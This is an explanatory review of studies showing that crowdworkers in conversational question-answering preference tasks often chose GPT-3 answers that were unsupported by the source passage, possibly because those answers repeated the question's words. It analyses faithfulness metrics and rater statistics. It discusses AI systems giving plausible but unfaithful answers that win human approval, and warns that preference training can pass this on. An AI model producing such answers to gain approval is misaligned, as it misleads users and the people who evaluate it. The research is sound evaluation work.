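# Why human raters may prefer unfaithful answers that repeat the words of the question, and how to design preference tasks that avoid it

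## What do "faithful" and "lexically aligned" mean, and how are they measured?

In conversational question answering, a system answers a series of questions in a dialogue, where a later question may only make sense in light of earlier ones. For example, a user might ask what George Harrison's first solo album was, then how old he was when it came out. The system usually searches a collection of documents for a passage that contains the answer before replying. To compare two systems, researchers often run a preference task, in which a rater sees the dialogue with two candidate answers and picks the better one. Developers also train language models on human preferences, so a mistake that raters make regularly can end up in the models too.

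Raters may mistakenly prefer answers that repeat the words of the question. *The Dangers of trusting Stochastic Parrots* (Chiesurin, Dimakopoulos and colleagues, 2023) found that raters often picked the answers of GPT-3, a large general-purpose language model, over those of a smaller system trained for the task, although about half or more of the GPT-3 answers they picked were unfaithful to the source passage. The GPT-3 answers also repeated far more of the users' words, and the researchers thought this explained much of the preference. To test that explanation, researchers must first decide which answers count as unfaithful and how much each answer repeats the user's words.

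Chiesurin and colleagues took their questions from the development set of TopiOCQA (Adlakha et al., 2021), a dataset of dialogues that move from topic to topic. The development set has 205 dialogues with 2,514 turns, and its human answers average about 11 words. Three systems answered the questions. The baseline model, DPR+FiD, pairs a retriever that finds passages (Dense Passage Retriever) with a reader, trained on TopiOCQA, that writes an answer from them (Fusion-in-Decoder). DPR+GPT-3 uses the same retriever, but GPT-3 writes the answer. Closed-book GPT-3 gets only the dialogue and answers from what it learned in training.

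### Plausible, grounded, faithful, true

An answer is *plausible* if someone who has not seen the source passage would accept it as a reply to the dialogue. It is *grounded* if the passage states it, in the same words or in a paraphrase. It is *faithful* if the passage supports it and it responds to the question in its dialogue. It is *true* if it fits the facts, whatever the passage says.

"Grounded" and "faithful" are the easiest two terms to confuse, and Chiesurin and colleagues use an invented example to distinguish them. A user who has been talking about European countries asks for the capital of Spain. The system has a document about European capitals and replies "Castellano", a name for the Spanish language. The reply is grounded if that word occurs somewhere in the document, but it is still unfaithful because it does not correctly answer the question.

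An answer can be true but not faithful, or the reverse. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) includes GPT-3.5's answer to a question about where the band One Direction comes from. Part of the answer, that the band is from Mullingar, is correct, but the text that the model received doesn't support it. *SCAI-QReCC Shared Task on Conversational Question Answering* (Vakulenko, Kiesel and Fröbe, 2022) includes a faithful answer that is no longer true. The question was whether nurse practitioners or physician assistants earn more. A human answerer, relying on a web page with median pay for 2017, put nurse practitioners ahead, at $110,930 against $104,860. Another passage, with figures for May 2019, had physician assistants ahead, at $112,260 against $109,820, so an answer that is faithful to the first page is wrong for 2019. One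 of the competing systems replied with average salaries of $65,000 and $30,000, which reads like a good answer but is neither true nor faithful.

That last reply is why researchers tend to ask about plausibility and faithfulness separately. In the 2023 study, Vakulenko and colleagues had two annotators, one hired and the other a co-author of the paper, rate answers to 500 questions per system in two stages. The annotators first judged whether a reply was plausible without seeing the document. If it was, they then saw the document and judged whether the reply was grounded and faithful. DPR+GPT-3's answers were all plausible, so a rater who judged only how well they fit the conversation would have accepted every one, but only 46.2% were grounded and 39.6% were faithful.

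### The formal definition

Chiesurin and colleagues also give a definition in logical notation, with two conditions. First, some non-empty part of the available knowledge must entail the answer, which means the answer cannot be false if everything in that part is true. Second, the answer must have an *explicature* in the dialogue, a full sentence that spells out what the answer conveys at that point.

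They take the notion of explicature from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), whose *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* illustrates it with the George Harrison dialogue. On its own, the reply "25 years old" is a fragment that nobody could check against a source. Its explicature is that George Harrison was 25 years old when "Wonderwall Music" was released, which can be checked. The reply "the band was The Beatles" would have no explicature, because no band had been mentioned and it is unclear which one the reply is about.

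Chiesurin and colleagues (2023) credit the first condition to the TopiOCQA paper, but the wording is almost exactly that of Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) in *FaithDial*, a collection of dialogues from which annotators had edited out unsupported statements. Chiesurin and colleagues added the second condition.

Read strictly, the two conditions don't quite settle the case of "Castellano". The reply passes the second condition because it has an explicature (that the capital of Spain is Castellano). But the first condition applies to the reply itself, a bare noun, and it is hard to say what it would mean for a document to entail a noun. Rashkin and colleagues avoid this problem by testing whether a reader would agree with the explicature, that is, whether the capital of Spain is Castellano according to the source. No reader would agree, so the reply fails the test, as it should.

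The formal definition has a second gap, because a response can meet both conditions without answering the question. If the system had replied with some other fact about Spain stated in the document, the document would entail the reply and the reply would make sense in context. Dziri and colleagues call such replies faithful but uncooperative, and they classify 8.5% of the responses in Wizard of Wikipedia, a widely used dialogue dataset, this way. The criterion that Chiesurin and colleagues state in plain words excludes these replies, because it requires a faithful response to answer the question and follow from the dialogue. Their human judgements of faithfulness use this version, which is stricter than the formula.

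### Counting repeated words

Lexical alignment is a term from the study of conversation, where it refers to speakers taking up each other's words. The 2023 study approximates it by counting the single words that the answer shares with the user's latest question. Three figures come out of the count:

```
precision = shared words / words in the answer
recall    = shared words / words in the question
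F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are. It is common in question answering, where it is usually used to compare a system's answer with a reference answer. *SQuAD* (2016), a well-known reading-comprehension benchmark, uses it this way, and the same formulas appear in *BOS Summary* (2026). Measuring lexical alignment only requires replacing the reference answer with the question.

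One example is the question "When was the Forth Bridge opened?" with a passage that reads "The Forth Bridge was opened on 4 March 1890." Answer A is "The Forth Bridge was opened in 1882." Answer B is "4 March 1890." Only B is correct. A repeats five of the question's six words, all except "when", so its alignment recall is 5/6, or 0.83. A has seven words, so its precision is 5/7, and its F1 is 0.77. B shares no words with the question, so it scores zero on all three measures.

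The count is crude because it includes words like "the" and "was", which are two of the five words that A shares with the question. The reply "The Tay Bridge was opened in 1887" would have a recall of 4/6 even though it is about a different bridge. (The *SQuAD* version of F1 leaves out articles, which would bring A's recall to 4/5 and change little else.) The count also ignores words from earlier in the dialogue. Chiesurin and colleagues list this as a limitation, but say that in the examples they checked by hand, most alignment was between a question and the answer right after it.

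Recall also tends to rise with answer length, because a longer answer has more room for the question's words, and GPT-3's answers were more than twice as long as the baseline's. Average recall was 37.0% for DPR+GPT-3 and 38.0% for closed-book GPT-3, compared with 8.7% for the baseline and 10.8% for the human answers. But length cannot fully explain the gap, because precision, which divides by answer length, was also higher for the two GPT-3 systems, at 14.8% and 18.3%, compared with 6.1% for the baseline.

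### Counting words shared with the passage

To measure grounding automatically, researchers often compute the same F1 between the answer and the source text. This measure is called Knowledge-F1, or K-F1, and is associated with *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021). In the bridge example, K-F1 gives the wrong answer, A, a higher score than B. Answer A shares five of the passage's nine words, for a precision of 5/7, a recall of 5/9 and a K-F1 of 0.625. Answer B consists entirely of words from the passage, so its precision is 1, but it covers only three of the nine, and its K-F1 is 0.5. All five words that A shares with the passage are also in the question, so a system could have produced them without seeing the passage.

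To deal with this, Chiesurin and colleagues proposed a variant, K-F1++, which removes the question's words from the answer before computing its overlap with the passage. This leaves only "in 1882" in A, and neither word is in the passage, so A's score drops to 0. No words are removed from B, so its score stays at 0.5.

| | Answer A (wrong) | Answer B (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment recall | 0.83 | 0 |
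| Knowledge-F1 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| K-F1++ | 0 | 0.5 |

Measures that compare an answer with a reference answer have the same weakness. One baseline from Vakulenko and colleagues submits the question as its answer, and they call it surprisingly hard to beat. In the part of the competition where systems received questions already rewritten to stand alone, this baseline had an F1 of 0.224, compared with 0.302 for the best entry. Several entries with retrieval and answer-writing components scored below 0.2.

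Here are the 2023 study's scores on both measures, along with alignment recall and the share of answers that the two annotators judged faithful. All figures are percentages.

| | Alignment recall | Knowledge-F1 | K-F1++ | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR+FiD (baseline) | 8.7 | 21.3 | 19.0 | 57.8 |
| DPR+GPT-3 | 37.0 | 28.4 | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Closed-book GPT-3 | 38.0 | 20.2 | 15.7 | 22.0 |
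| Human answers | 10.8 | 33.0 | 29.3 | 93.0 |

Removing the question's words lowers the baseline's score by 2.3 points, DPR+GPT-3's by 5.8 and closed-book GPT-3's by 4.5. Chiesurin and colleagues suggest that the GPT-3 systems probably lose more because their answers repeat more of the question. The relative losses are consistent with this, since the baseline and the human answers each lose about a tenth of their score, while the two GPT-3 systems lose a fifth or slightly more.

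They also write that the GPT-3 variants keep better grounding scores than the baseline even on K-F1++, but their figures support this only for DPR+GPT-3. Closed-book GPT-3 scores lower than the baseline on K-F1++ (15.7 to 19.0), as it does on plain Knowledge-F1. The error matters somewhat because the corrected result is less puzzling. One would expect a model without access to the passage to share fewer words with it than a model that reads it.

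DPR+GPT-3 is harder to explain. It beats the baseline on both overlap measures, but the annotators found its answers faithful far less often. So either the annotators or the measures are inaccurate, and there is separate evidence against the measures. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* compared automatic scores with the judgements of graduate students in language processing, who decided whether the gold passage fully supported each of 544 answers from four newer models. Spearman's rank correlation with those judgements, which can run from −1 to 1, was −0.10 for Knowledge-F1 and −0.06 for K-F1++, so neither measure helped to tell supported answers from unsupported ones.

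The same paper attributes this to F1 being symmetrical when grounding is not. The passage should contain the answer, but the answer need not contain the whole passage. With a 100-word passage, a three-word answer copied from it scores a K-F1 of about 0.06, while a rambling 25-word answer with ten words that aren't in the passage scores 0.24. This would favour DPR+GPT-3, whose answers averaged 24 words, compared with nine for the baseline. The effect may have been milder in the 2023 study, which compared answers with a rationale chosen from the gold passage, not necessarily the whole passage.

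K-Precision drops the recall half of the formula and measures only the share of the answer's words that occur in the passage. It correlated much better with human judgements (0.50), close to GPT-4 acting as a judge (0.55). It also gets the bridge example right, with 0.71 for A and 1 for B. Removing the question's words first, as K-F1++ does, lowered K-Precision's correlation to 0.44, perhaps because this lowers the score of harmless repetition as well as the misleading kind. For example, an answer that copies the bridge passage word for word is completely faithful, but its score drops from 1 on K-F1 to 0.62 on K-F1++ because most of what it says is also in the question.

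Even K-Precision only counts words. Eight of the nine words in "The Forth Bridge was opened on 4 March 1882" appear in the passage, so the answer scores 0.89 even though the wrong year makes it false. The students who judged the 544 answers saw real cases like this, including a reply about dragonflies that followed its passage closely but changed some of the flight speeds. The reply "Castellano" has a K-Precision of 1 if the document on European capitals contains that word.

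## What did the 2023 preference experiment find?

The main results of the 2023 study rest on human judgements because counts of shared words are a poor guide to whether a passage supports an answer. Chiesurin and colleagues had two expert annotators judge whether answers were faithful, then had a larger group of crowdworkers pick the better answer from each pair. The crowdworkers chose DPR+GPT-3 about twice as often as the baseline model, although the experts had judged nearly half of the chosen DPR+GPT-3 answers unfaithful.

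### Where the answers came from

Each TopiOCQA question has a gold passage from Wikipedia. The answers came from four sources: the baseline model, DPR+GPT-3, closed-book GPT-3 and the people who wrote the dataset's own answers. The baseline and DPR+GPT-3 are open-book systems, because they receive retrieved passages as well as the dialogue.

For DPR+GPT-3, the researchers put the retrieved passages and the dialogue into one prompt and used GPT-3's output as the answer. They decided against refining the prompt or training GPT-3 further on TopiOCQA to make its answers more like the dataset's. This was partly because of the work involved, and partly because people who use a language model through a search engine or chat window don't get one tuned to a particular dataset either.

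This makes the comparison realistic but uneven. The baseline had learned from TopiOCQA's human answers to respond briefly and often in fragments, while GPT-3 mostly wrote full sentences. Raters were therefore comparing the systems' writing styles as well as their claims.

The difference in style also affects scores against human reference answers, where the baseline did best. Its F1 was 55.3, close to the 55.8 that Adlakha and colleagues reported for their best model when they released the dataset. DPR+GPT-3 scored 37.4 and closed-book GPT-3 scored 33.9. The baseline matched a reference answer exactly in 33.0% of cases, compared with 5.9% for DPR+GPT-3.

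### The expert judgements

The two annotators judged answers from each source on 500 instances. All figures are percentages.

| | Plausible | Grounded | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR+FiD (baseline) | 97.2 | 62.4 | 57.8 |
| DPR+GPT-3 | 100.0 | 46.2 | 39.6 |
| Closed-book GPT-3 | 91.6 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Human answers | 99.8 | 98.6 | 93.0 |

The best and worst of the four sources are less than nine points apart in plausibility, compared with 71 points in faithfulness. The annotators found one in 500 human answers implausible, and DPR+GPT-3 did slightly better. Someone who sees only the dialogue would accept more than nine in ten of closed-book GPT-3's answers, but the passage supports fewer than one in four.

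The gap between the grounded and faithful columns shows how often an answer was in the passage but still failed, like "Castellano" as the capital of Spain. This was rare for the three systems. DPR+GPT-3 had 302 unfaithful answers out of 500, and only 33 of them were grounded. The other 269, or about nine in ten, were unfaithful because the gold passage did not state them. (The human answers show the opposite pattern, with 28 of their 35 unfaithful answers grounded.)

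So an "unfaithful" GPT-3 answer in this experiment nearly always adds information that isn't in the gold passage. That information may be false, or it may be true and come from somewhere else. DPR can return passages other than the gold one, and GPT-3 may have repeated one of those accurately. The annotators would still have marked such an answer as unfaithful, because they judged answers against the gold passage.

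The expert labels were made carefully but may be biased. The written guidelines warned that answers might read fluently but contain slight inaccuracies, and asked annotators to read as if proofreading. The team also ran pilot rounds until the annotators had resolved all their disagreements. But one of the two annotators was a co-author, who presumably knew what the team was looking for, and GPT-3's longer answers would have been easy to recognise.

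Two automatic measures that test for support rather than count words give the experts' ratings some independent backing. Critic, a classifier trained to detect whether a response follows from a text, scored the baseline 55.9, DPR+GPT-3 63.2 and closed-book GPT-3 59.2, where lower is better. Q², which checks faithfulness through question answering, scored them 32.8, 26.5 and 19.9, where higher is better. Both measures rank the baseline as the most faithful of the three, as the experts did. They differ on which GPT-3 system is worse, and only Q² matches the experts' order.

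### The crowdworkers' choices

For the preference task, Chiesurin and colleagues took 250 of the 500 instances and compared the baseline's answer with an answer from each of the other three sources. Five raters judged each pair, giving 1,250 judgements per comparison and 3,750 in all. The 115 raters were from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, and worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each task paid $0.29, and no worker could do more than 40.

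Raters saw the dialogue, the question, the gold passage and the two answers. They could choose one answer, mark both as high quality or mark both as low quality. A judgement of "both" counts as choosing each answer, so the percentages for a comparison can add up to more than 100.

| Baseline compared with | Chose baseline | Chose other source | Unfaithful share of baseline choices | Unfaithful share of other choices |
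|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR+GPT-3 | 33% (417) | 70% (883) | 15% (63) | 48% (424) |
| Closed-book GPT-3 | 43% (539) | 45% (559) | 16% (88) | 66% (373) |
| Human answers | 46% (578) | 74% (931) | 5% (31) | 6% (52) |

DPR+GPT-3 and the human answers both beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin, while closed-book GPT-3 roughly tied with the baseline. The researchers used a chi-squared test, which checks whether counts differ from an even split by more than chance would explain. The test assumes independent judgements, but these were not independent, because five people judged each pair and each person judged many pairs (about 33 on average, if each paid task held one pair).

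That is unlikely to matter for DPR+GPT-3's lead. With counts of 883 and 417, the test statistic is about 167, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual level. Even if the five raters of each pair had always agreed, leaving only 250 independent judgements, the statistic would still be about 33.

### Did raters prefer unfaithful answers to faithful ones?

Chiesurin and colleagues say their most striking result is that raters preferred unfaithful answers to faithful ones, or rejected both, even though they could see the gold passage. They say this supports their hypothesis that repeated words strongly influence people's choices. But their published figures don't establish that raters preferred unfaithful answers.

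Raters chose faithful answers more often than unfaithful ones in all three comparisons. When they compared the baseline with DPR+GPT-3, they chose faithful answers 813 times and unfaithful answers 487 times, counting answers from both sides. The totals were 637 and 461 when they compared the baseline with closed-book GPT-3, and 1,426 and 83 when they compared it with the human answers.

Raters could still have passed over a faithful answer for an unfaithful one in many individual pairs. To count those cases, one needs to know whether each of the two answers was faithful, and the researchers report this only for the answer that the rater chose. There are four possible kinds of pair:

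| Baseline answer | DPR+GPT-3 answer | What it means to choose only the DPR+GPT-3 answer |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Faithful | The rater preferred one faithful answer to another |
| Faithful | Unfaithful | The rater passed over a faithful answer for an unfaithful one |
| Unfaithful | Faithful | The rater chose the only faithful answer |
| Unfaithful | Unfaithful | The rater had no faithful answer to choose |

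The published totals for this comparison do not show how often raters chose an unfaithful DPR+GPT-3 answer over a faithful baseline answer, which is the behaviour the researchers describe. Raters chose unfaithful DPR+GPT-3 answers 424 times, but the baseline answer may have been unfaithful in those cases too. If both answers were unfaithful in 85 of the 250 pairs, those pairs would have received 425 judgements, enough to account for all 424 choices. The same is true if only the baseline answer was faithful in 85 pairs, so the number of times raters chose an unfaithful answer over a faithful one could be as low as 0 or as high as 424.

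The truth is probably somewhere in between. If the 250 pairs had the same rates of faithfulness as the experts' 500 instances, and the two systems failed independently, both answers would be unfaithful in about 64 pairs. Those pairs could account for at most 320 of the 424 choices. At least 100 or so would have to come from pairs where the baseline's answer was faithful, though the rater may have marked both answers as high quality in some of these.

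However, the two systems probably didn't fail independently, because they share a retriever. When DPR misses the relevant passage, neither the baseline nor GPT-3 receives it, and both are likely to give an answer that the gold passage doesn't support. This would increase the number of pairs without a faithful answer and lower the minimum of 100. With 85 such pairs, the minimum would be zero. Some raters probably did choose unfaithful answers over faithful ones, but the published table isn't enough to determine how many.

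Anyone with the raw data could easily produce the missing figures by sorting the judgements into the four kinds of pair in the table above, since the experts had already labelled the answers. Until someone does, it is safer to say, as Chiesurin and colleagues do in their introduction, that people preferred the open-book GPT-3 system although about half of the answers they preferred were unfaithful.

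### Were raters sensitive to faithfulness at all?

In every comparison, the answers raters chose from a system were faithful more often than that system's answers in general. If raters had ignored faithfulness, the two rates should have been about equal. For DPR+GPT-3, 52% of the chosen answers were faithful, compared with 39.6% overall in the expert judgements. The figures for closed-book GPT-3 were 33% and 22.0%, and those for the human answers were 94% and 93.0%, where there was little room to improve. The difference was largest for the baseline, with 84% to 95% of its chosen answers faithful, depending on its opponent, compared with 57.8% overall.

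One can turn these figures into a rough chance that raters chose an answer when they saw it. This again requires the assumption that the 250 instances had the same mix of faithful and unfaithful answers as the 500. On that assumption, about 99 of DPR+GPT-3's 250 answers were faithful. Five raters saw each, which gives 495 opportunities to choose a faithful answer, and raters took 459 of them, or 93%. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

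| | Chosen when faithful | Chosen when unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| DPR+GPT-3 | 93% | 56% |
| Baseline, against DPR+GPT-3 | 49% | 12% |
| Closed-book GPT-3 | 68% | 38% |
| Baseline, against closed-book GPT-3 | 62% | 17% |

On these estimates, faithfulness made raters much more likely to choose an answer, whichever system wrote it. But they chose unfaithful DPR+GPT-3 answers slightly more often (56%) than faithful baseline answers (49%). Raters could well have noticed whether answers were faithful, but liked something else about GPT-3's unfaithful answers enough to choose them anyway.

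The assumption about the sample is the weak point. Chiesurin and colleagues describe it only as 250 "faithful and unfaithful instances", and they may have deliberately balanced the two. The 93% is suspicious because it would mean that raters almost never rejected a faithful DPR+GPT-3 answer. The sample may well have contained more of these answers than assumed.

If half of DPR+GPT-3's answers in the sample were faithful, raters chose 73% of the faithful answers and 68% of the unfaithful ones, a small difference. For closed-book GPT-3, an even split would reverse the result, with raters choosing 30% of the faithful answers and 60% of the unfaithful ones. The evidence from the two GPT-3 systems therefore depends heavily on what share of each system's sampled answers were faithful, which the researchers didn't report.

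The baseline's figures are stronger evidence that raters favored faithful answers. If raters were indifferent to faithfulness, about 85% of the baseline's answers in the sample must have been faithful, compared with 57.8% in the larger set. But raters may have favored faithful answers without checking the passage, since some of the baseline's unfaithful answers may have looked bad for other reasons, such as not fitting the question.

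Comparing the two GPT-3 systems also gives some evidence that content mattered. Raters preferred GPT-3 to the baseline in 70% of judgements when it had retrieved passages and in 45% when it didn't. The same model wrote both sets of answers, and they were similar in length and in how much of the question they repeated. However, the passages gave GPT-3 more information, and the share of faithful answers was higher with them (39.6%) than without them (22.0%). GPT-3 also gave more implausible answers without passages, but these made up only 8.4% of its total, probably too few to explain a drop of 25 points.

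The human answers were almost always faithful, and raters clearly preferred them to the baseline's. They were nearly as short as the baseline's and repeated few of the question's words, so an answer could evidently win for other reasons.

### A "better" answer need not be a supported one

It is also unclear how the raters understood their task. They were told to decide carefully which answer was "better" and to find a reason for choosing it, but they were not told to reject an answer that the passage failed to support. The instructions described the passage as a document "to back up the claims made in the answers", which some raters may have taken to mean that it supported both. The experts, by contrast, were told to judge how well an answer represented its source.

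An unfaithful answer can be more useful than a faithful one. Chiesurin and colleagues often saw answers with extra information that might have been true but wasn't in the passage, and they left checking it to future work. Suppose the passage is "The Forth Bridge was opened on 4 March 1890." An answer that adds that the Prince of Wales opened the bridge is true but unfaithful, because the passage doesn't mention him. A rater could reasonably prefer that answer to the date alone, but would be wrong to prefer "The Forth Bridge was opened in 1882." Both choices would go into the table as a preference for an unfaithful answer.

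Nobody knows how the 424 unfaithful choices divide between these two kinds, so the results can't show how often raters were misled about the facts. How much the division matters depends on what the system is for. If a company's assistant must answer only from the company's policy documents, even a true addition is a fault, and the raters' preference for such answers is a problem for anyone who trains the assistant on it. For a person who wants to know about the bridge, only the wrong date does harm.

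### A result from 2023 on a retired model

The study used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that is now long out of date. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced the retirement of its older GPT-3 models on 6 July 2023, the same month Chiesurin and colleagues published their paper, and shut down text-davinci-003 on 4 January 2024. The replacement it recommended, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, had a shutdown date of 28 September 2026. Nobody can now rerun the experiment with the original model through OpenAI's standard service, and there is no reason to expect a current model to be unfaithful at the same rate.

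The finding about raters may have held up better than the finding about models, since people still compare the answers but the models have been replaced. There appears to be no published replication with models from 2025 or 2026, although researchers have the means to run one. *Towards Stable and Personalised Profiles for Lexical Alignment in Spoken Human-Agent Dialogue* (Schaaij, 2025) describes a travel-planning study in which Srivastava and colleagues had GPT-4 turbo rewrite an assistant's replies to match the user's wording as much or as little as possible. Schaaij reports that the two versions differed in measured alignment, but not whether people preferred unfaithful answers.

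The most closely related later evidence on preferences is about citations. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes from users who had put their own questions to two anonymous models with web search. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to check whether each cited web page supported the claim attached to it. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates how differences between two answers relate to the chance that users prefer one over the other.

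Answers with more citations tended to win, even when the citations were irrelevant. The coefficient was 0.285 for citations that supported their claims and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, so an increase of one unit on the model's scale goes with a rise in the odds of winning of about 33% and 31%, respectively. As in the 2023 result, users seem to have rewarded a sign of support almost regardless of whether the support was there.

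The analysis by Miroyan and colleagues isn't a replication, because it concerns citations, not repeated words. They also stress that it is correlational. Answers with many irrelevant citations may also be longer or more detailed, and users in the same data tended to prefer longer answers.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) includes a related test in which people instead compared explanations of an AI agent's behaviour. Made-up (hallucinated) content had no significant effect on preference in most comparisons. The researchers conclude that participants couldn't detect it, because the hallucinations they reported weren't significantly related to the ones actually present. But the estimate of this relationship is very imprecise. The odds ratio was 1.62, where 1 means no relation, and the reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly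 0.26 to 10, so the data are also compatible with participants being quite good at spotting made-up content.

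## Do the repeated words themselves win raters over?

Chiesurin and colleagues think that GPT-3 won many of its votes by repeating the users' words. The preference task can't confirm this, because GPT-3's answers also differed from the baseline's in length, grammar and content. In a second experiment, raters compared answers edited to differ only in wording. They put more trust in the answers with more repeated words, but every answer was correct, so the experiment can't show that repeated words lead people to choose a wrong one.

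### How GPT-3's answers differed from the baseline's

The researchers used software that analyses grammar to sort the answers into fragments ("4 March 1890"), single full sentences and multi-sentence answers. They also counted answers with a pronoun as the subject or direct object, such as "It was opened on 4 March 1890."

| | Mean length (words) | Alignment recall | Fragments | Single sentences | Several sentences | With a pronoun |
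|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR+FiD (baseline) | 9.1 | 8.7% | 64.6% | 33.4% | 2.0% | 23.1% |
| DPR+GPT-3 | 24.4 | 37.0% | 13.9% | 56.7% | 29.4% | 10.4% |
| Closed-book GPT-3 | 20.1 | 38.0% | 12.5% | 55.8% | 31.7% | 12.1% |
| Human answers | 11.2 | 10.8% | 57.0% | 36.2% | 6.8% | 18.7% |

The two GPT-3 systems differ from the baseline and the human answers in every column. Any of these differences could have won votes, and we can't tell from the vote totals which ones did.

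Repeated words were also a small part of what GPT-3 added. Alignment precision is the share of an answer's words that come from the question, so multiplying it by the average answer length gives a rough count of the repeated words. A DPR+GPT-3 answer had about 3.6 repeated words and 21 others, while a baseline answer had about 0.6 repeated words and 8.5 others. Multiplying two averages is imprecise, but it suggests that a typical DPR+GPT-3 answer had three more repeated words than a baseline answer and twelve more words that weren't in the question.

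Raters could explain their choices in a comment box. Judging from these comments, Chiesurin and colleagues say that raters mostly preferred GPT-3's answers for qualities such as the amount and variety of information and the conversational style. Repetition could still have influenced raters without their noticing. *Talk to Me on My Level* (Spillner and Wenig, 2021) cites earlier research in which speakers usually didn't notice when a partner adopted their words.

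Repetition alone doesn't explain the raters' choices. Of the three sources they compared with the baseline, they chose closed-book GPT-3 least often (in 45% of judgements), even though it has the highest alignment on all three measures. They chose the human answers, which repeated few of the question's words, most often (74%).

Repetition may still have helped. Closed-book GPT-3 roughly tied with the baseline even though its answers were faithful far less often. Something probably made up for that, perhaps the repeated words, the full sentences or the extra detail. One could try to estimate each feature's separate effect from the raw judgements, as Miroyan and colleagues did for citations. This might not work well, because an answer that repeated the question was usually also a long, full sentence.

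### The trust experiment

To isolate the effect of wording, Chiesurin and colleagues edited faithful answers into matched pairs, with 15 pairs each for lexical alignment, full sentences and pronouns. They collected 20 judgements per pair, or 300 per feature, from 38 crowdworkers, who earned $0.20 per task. The workers saw the dialogue but no source passage, and chose the answer they found more trustworthy or ticked "I can't decide". In the alignment pairs, a recall of 0.5, or half of the question's words, separated high from low alignment.

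| Feature | More trusted version | Less trusted version | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical alignment | High: 58% | Low: 32% | 10% |
| Sentence form | Full sentence: 66% | Fragment: 26% | 7% |
| Pronouns | Without: 49% | With: 31% | 19% |

All three differences were statistically significant on the researchers' test, although that test treats the 20 votes on a pair as independent. Among raters who made a choice, 64% trusted the highly aligned answer more. This is the study's most direct evidence that wording alone affects people's judgement.

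It is less clear that the repeated words were what mattered, because the three features are hard to change separately. Here are three correct answers to the earlier question "When was the Forth Bridge opened?":

| Answer | Form | Alignment recall |
|---|---|---|
| "4 March 1890." | Fragment | 0 |
| "It was opened on 4 March 1890." | Sentence with a pronoun | 0.33 |
| "The Forth Bridge was opened on 4 March 1890." | Sentence without a pronoun | 0.83 |

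Turning the fragment into a sentence adds words from the question, and so does replacing the pronoun with a name. The second and third answers could be used to test pronouns, but they also fall on opposite sides of the 0.5 line for alignment. All three results could therefore come from raters liking repeated words. They could equally come from raters liking answers that make sense on their own, since a reader who hasn't seen the question can learn what happened on 4 March 1890 only from the third answer.

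A better comparison for the third answer would be "The crossing entered service on 4 March 1890." This is also a full sentence without a pronoun and is almost as long, but its recall is only 0.17. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers wrote their low-alignment answers, so they may or may not have been like this one. Even with this pair, a reader might trust the second version less because "the crossing" is vague, rather than because it doesn't repeat "the Forth Bridge".

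The trust experiment also can't explain GPT-3's success in the preference task. The researchers point out that GPT-3's answers tended to have all three features that raters trusted. Sentence form had the largest effect, with 72% of the raters who made a choice preferring the full sentence, and GPT-3 differs from the baseline in sentence form about as clearly as it does in alignment. DPR+GPT-3 received 68% of all the choices when raters compared it with the baseline. Either effect would be roughly big enough to produce that lead, so we can't tell from these numbers which explanation is better.

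The contrast in alignment may also have been sharper in the trust experiment. DPR+GPT-3's average recall of 37.0% is below the researchers' cutoff for high alignment. At least a quarter of its answers must have fallen below that cutoff, or the average would have been higher. Many of the answers that beat the baseline may therefore have counted as "low alignment" in the trust experiment.

### Preferring one correct answer to another

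The biggest limit of the trust experiment is that every answer was faithful. The researchers also told raters that all the answers were correct, so raters didn't have to give up accuracy to choose the one with more repeated words. Someone who would never knowingly accept a false answer could still have chosen the aligned version every time.

In the bridge example, the experiment could show that people trust "The Forth Bridge was opened on 4 March 1890" more than "4 March 1890." The worry in preference tasks is that raters will choose "The Forth Bridge was opened in 1882" over "4 March 1890." There, a rater has to notice the mistake and decide how much it matters. We can't infer how often people would fail at either step from their preference between two correct answers.

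It is also hard to know what raters meant by "trustworthy" after being told that both answers were correct. Some may have picked the clearer answer, or the one that sounded more like a helpful assistant. Others may not have believed the instruction and tried to guess which answer was right. Only the last of these judgements has much to do with mistaking an unfaithful answer for a faithful one.

Seeing the answers side by side may have made the difference in wording more noticeable too. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing headlines with an AI assistant, whose responses came with various kinds of explanation or none. The kind of explanation made no significant difference to participants' trust when they rated the responses one at a time, but most of the differences were significant when they ranked the same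 kinds of response against each other. The study concerned explanations, but a preference for repeated words could similarly disappear when a user sees only one answer.

### Does repetition make a system easier to use?

Other researchers have tested dialogue systems that reuse the user's words. *Measuring and implementing lexical alignment* (2025), a systematic review, reports that existing studies suggest such alignment benefits communication between people and artificial agents. The evidence is strongest for ease of use.

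Linnemann and Jucks (2018), in *Can I Trust the Spoken Dialogue System...*, had 130 people read questions aloud to a spoken dialogue system, which either reused the questions' words in its replies or didn't. Participants found the conversation more mentally demanding when it didn't.

Spillner and Wenig got a similar result with Konrad, a chatbot that answered typed questions about films at a fictional cinema. They compared three versions that drew on the same information, with 25 people using each. One filled in fixed templates, and another replaced words in those templates with the user's own terms, such as "story" for "plot". The third built its reply from the user's question, so "When does the movie start?" became "The movie starts at 20:00".

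Average workload, on a 100-point scale, was 45.6 for the fixed templates, 37.0 for the version that swapped in the user's terms and 34.4 for the version that rearranged the question. Only the difference between the fixed templates and the rearranging version was significant. The templates were also full sentences, so a dislike of fragments alone can't explain this result. However, the rearranging version also copied the user's punctuation and emoji, and its replies varied more.

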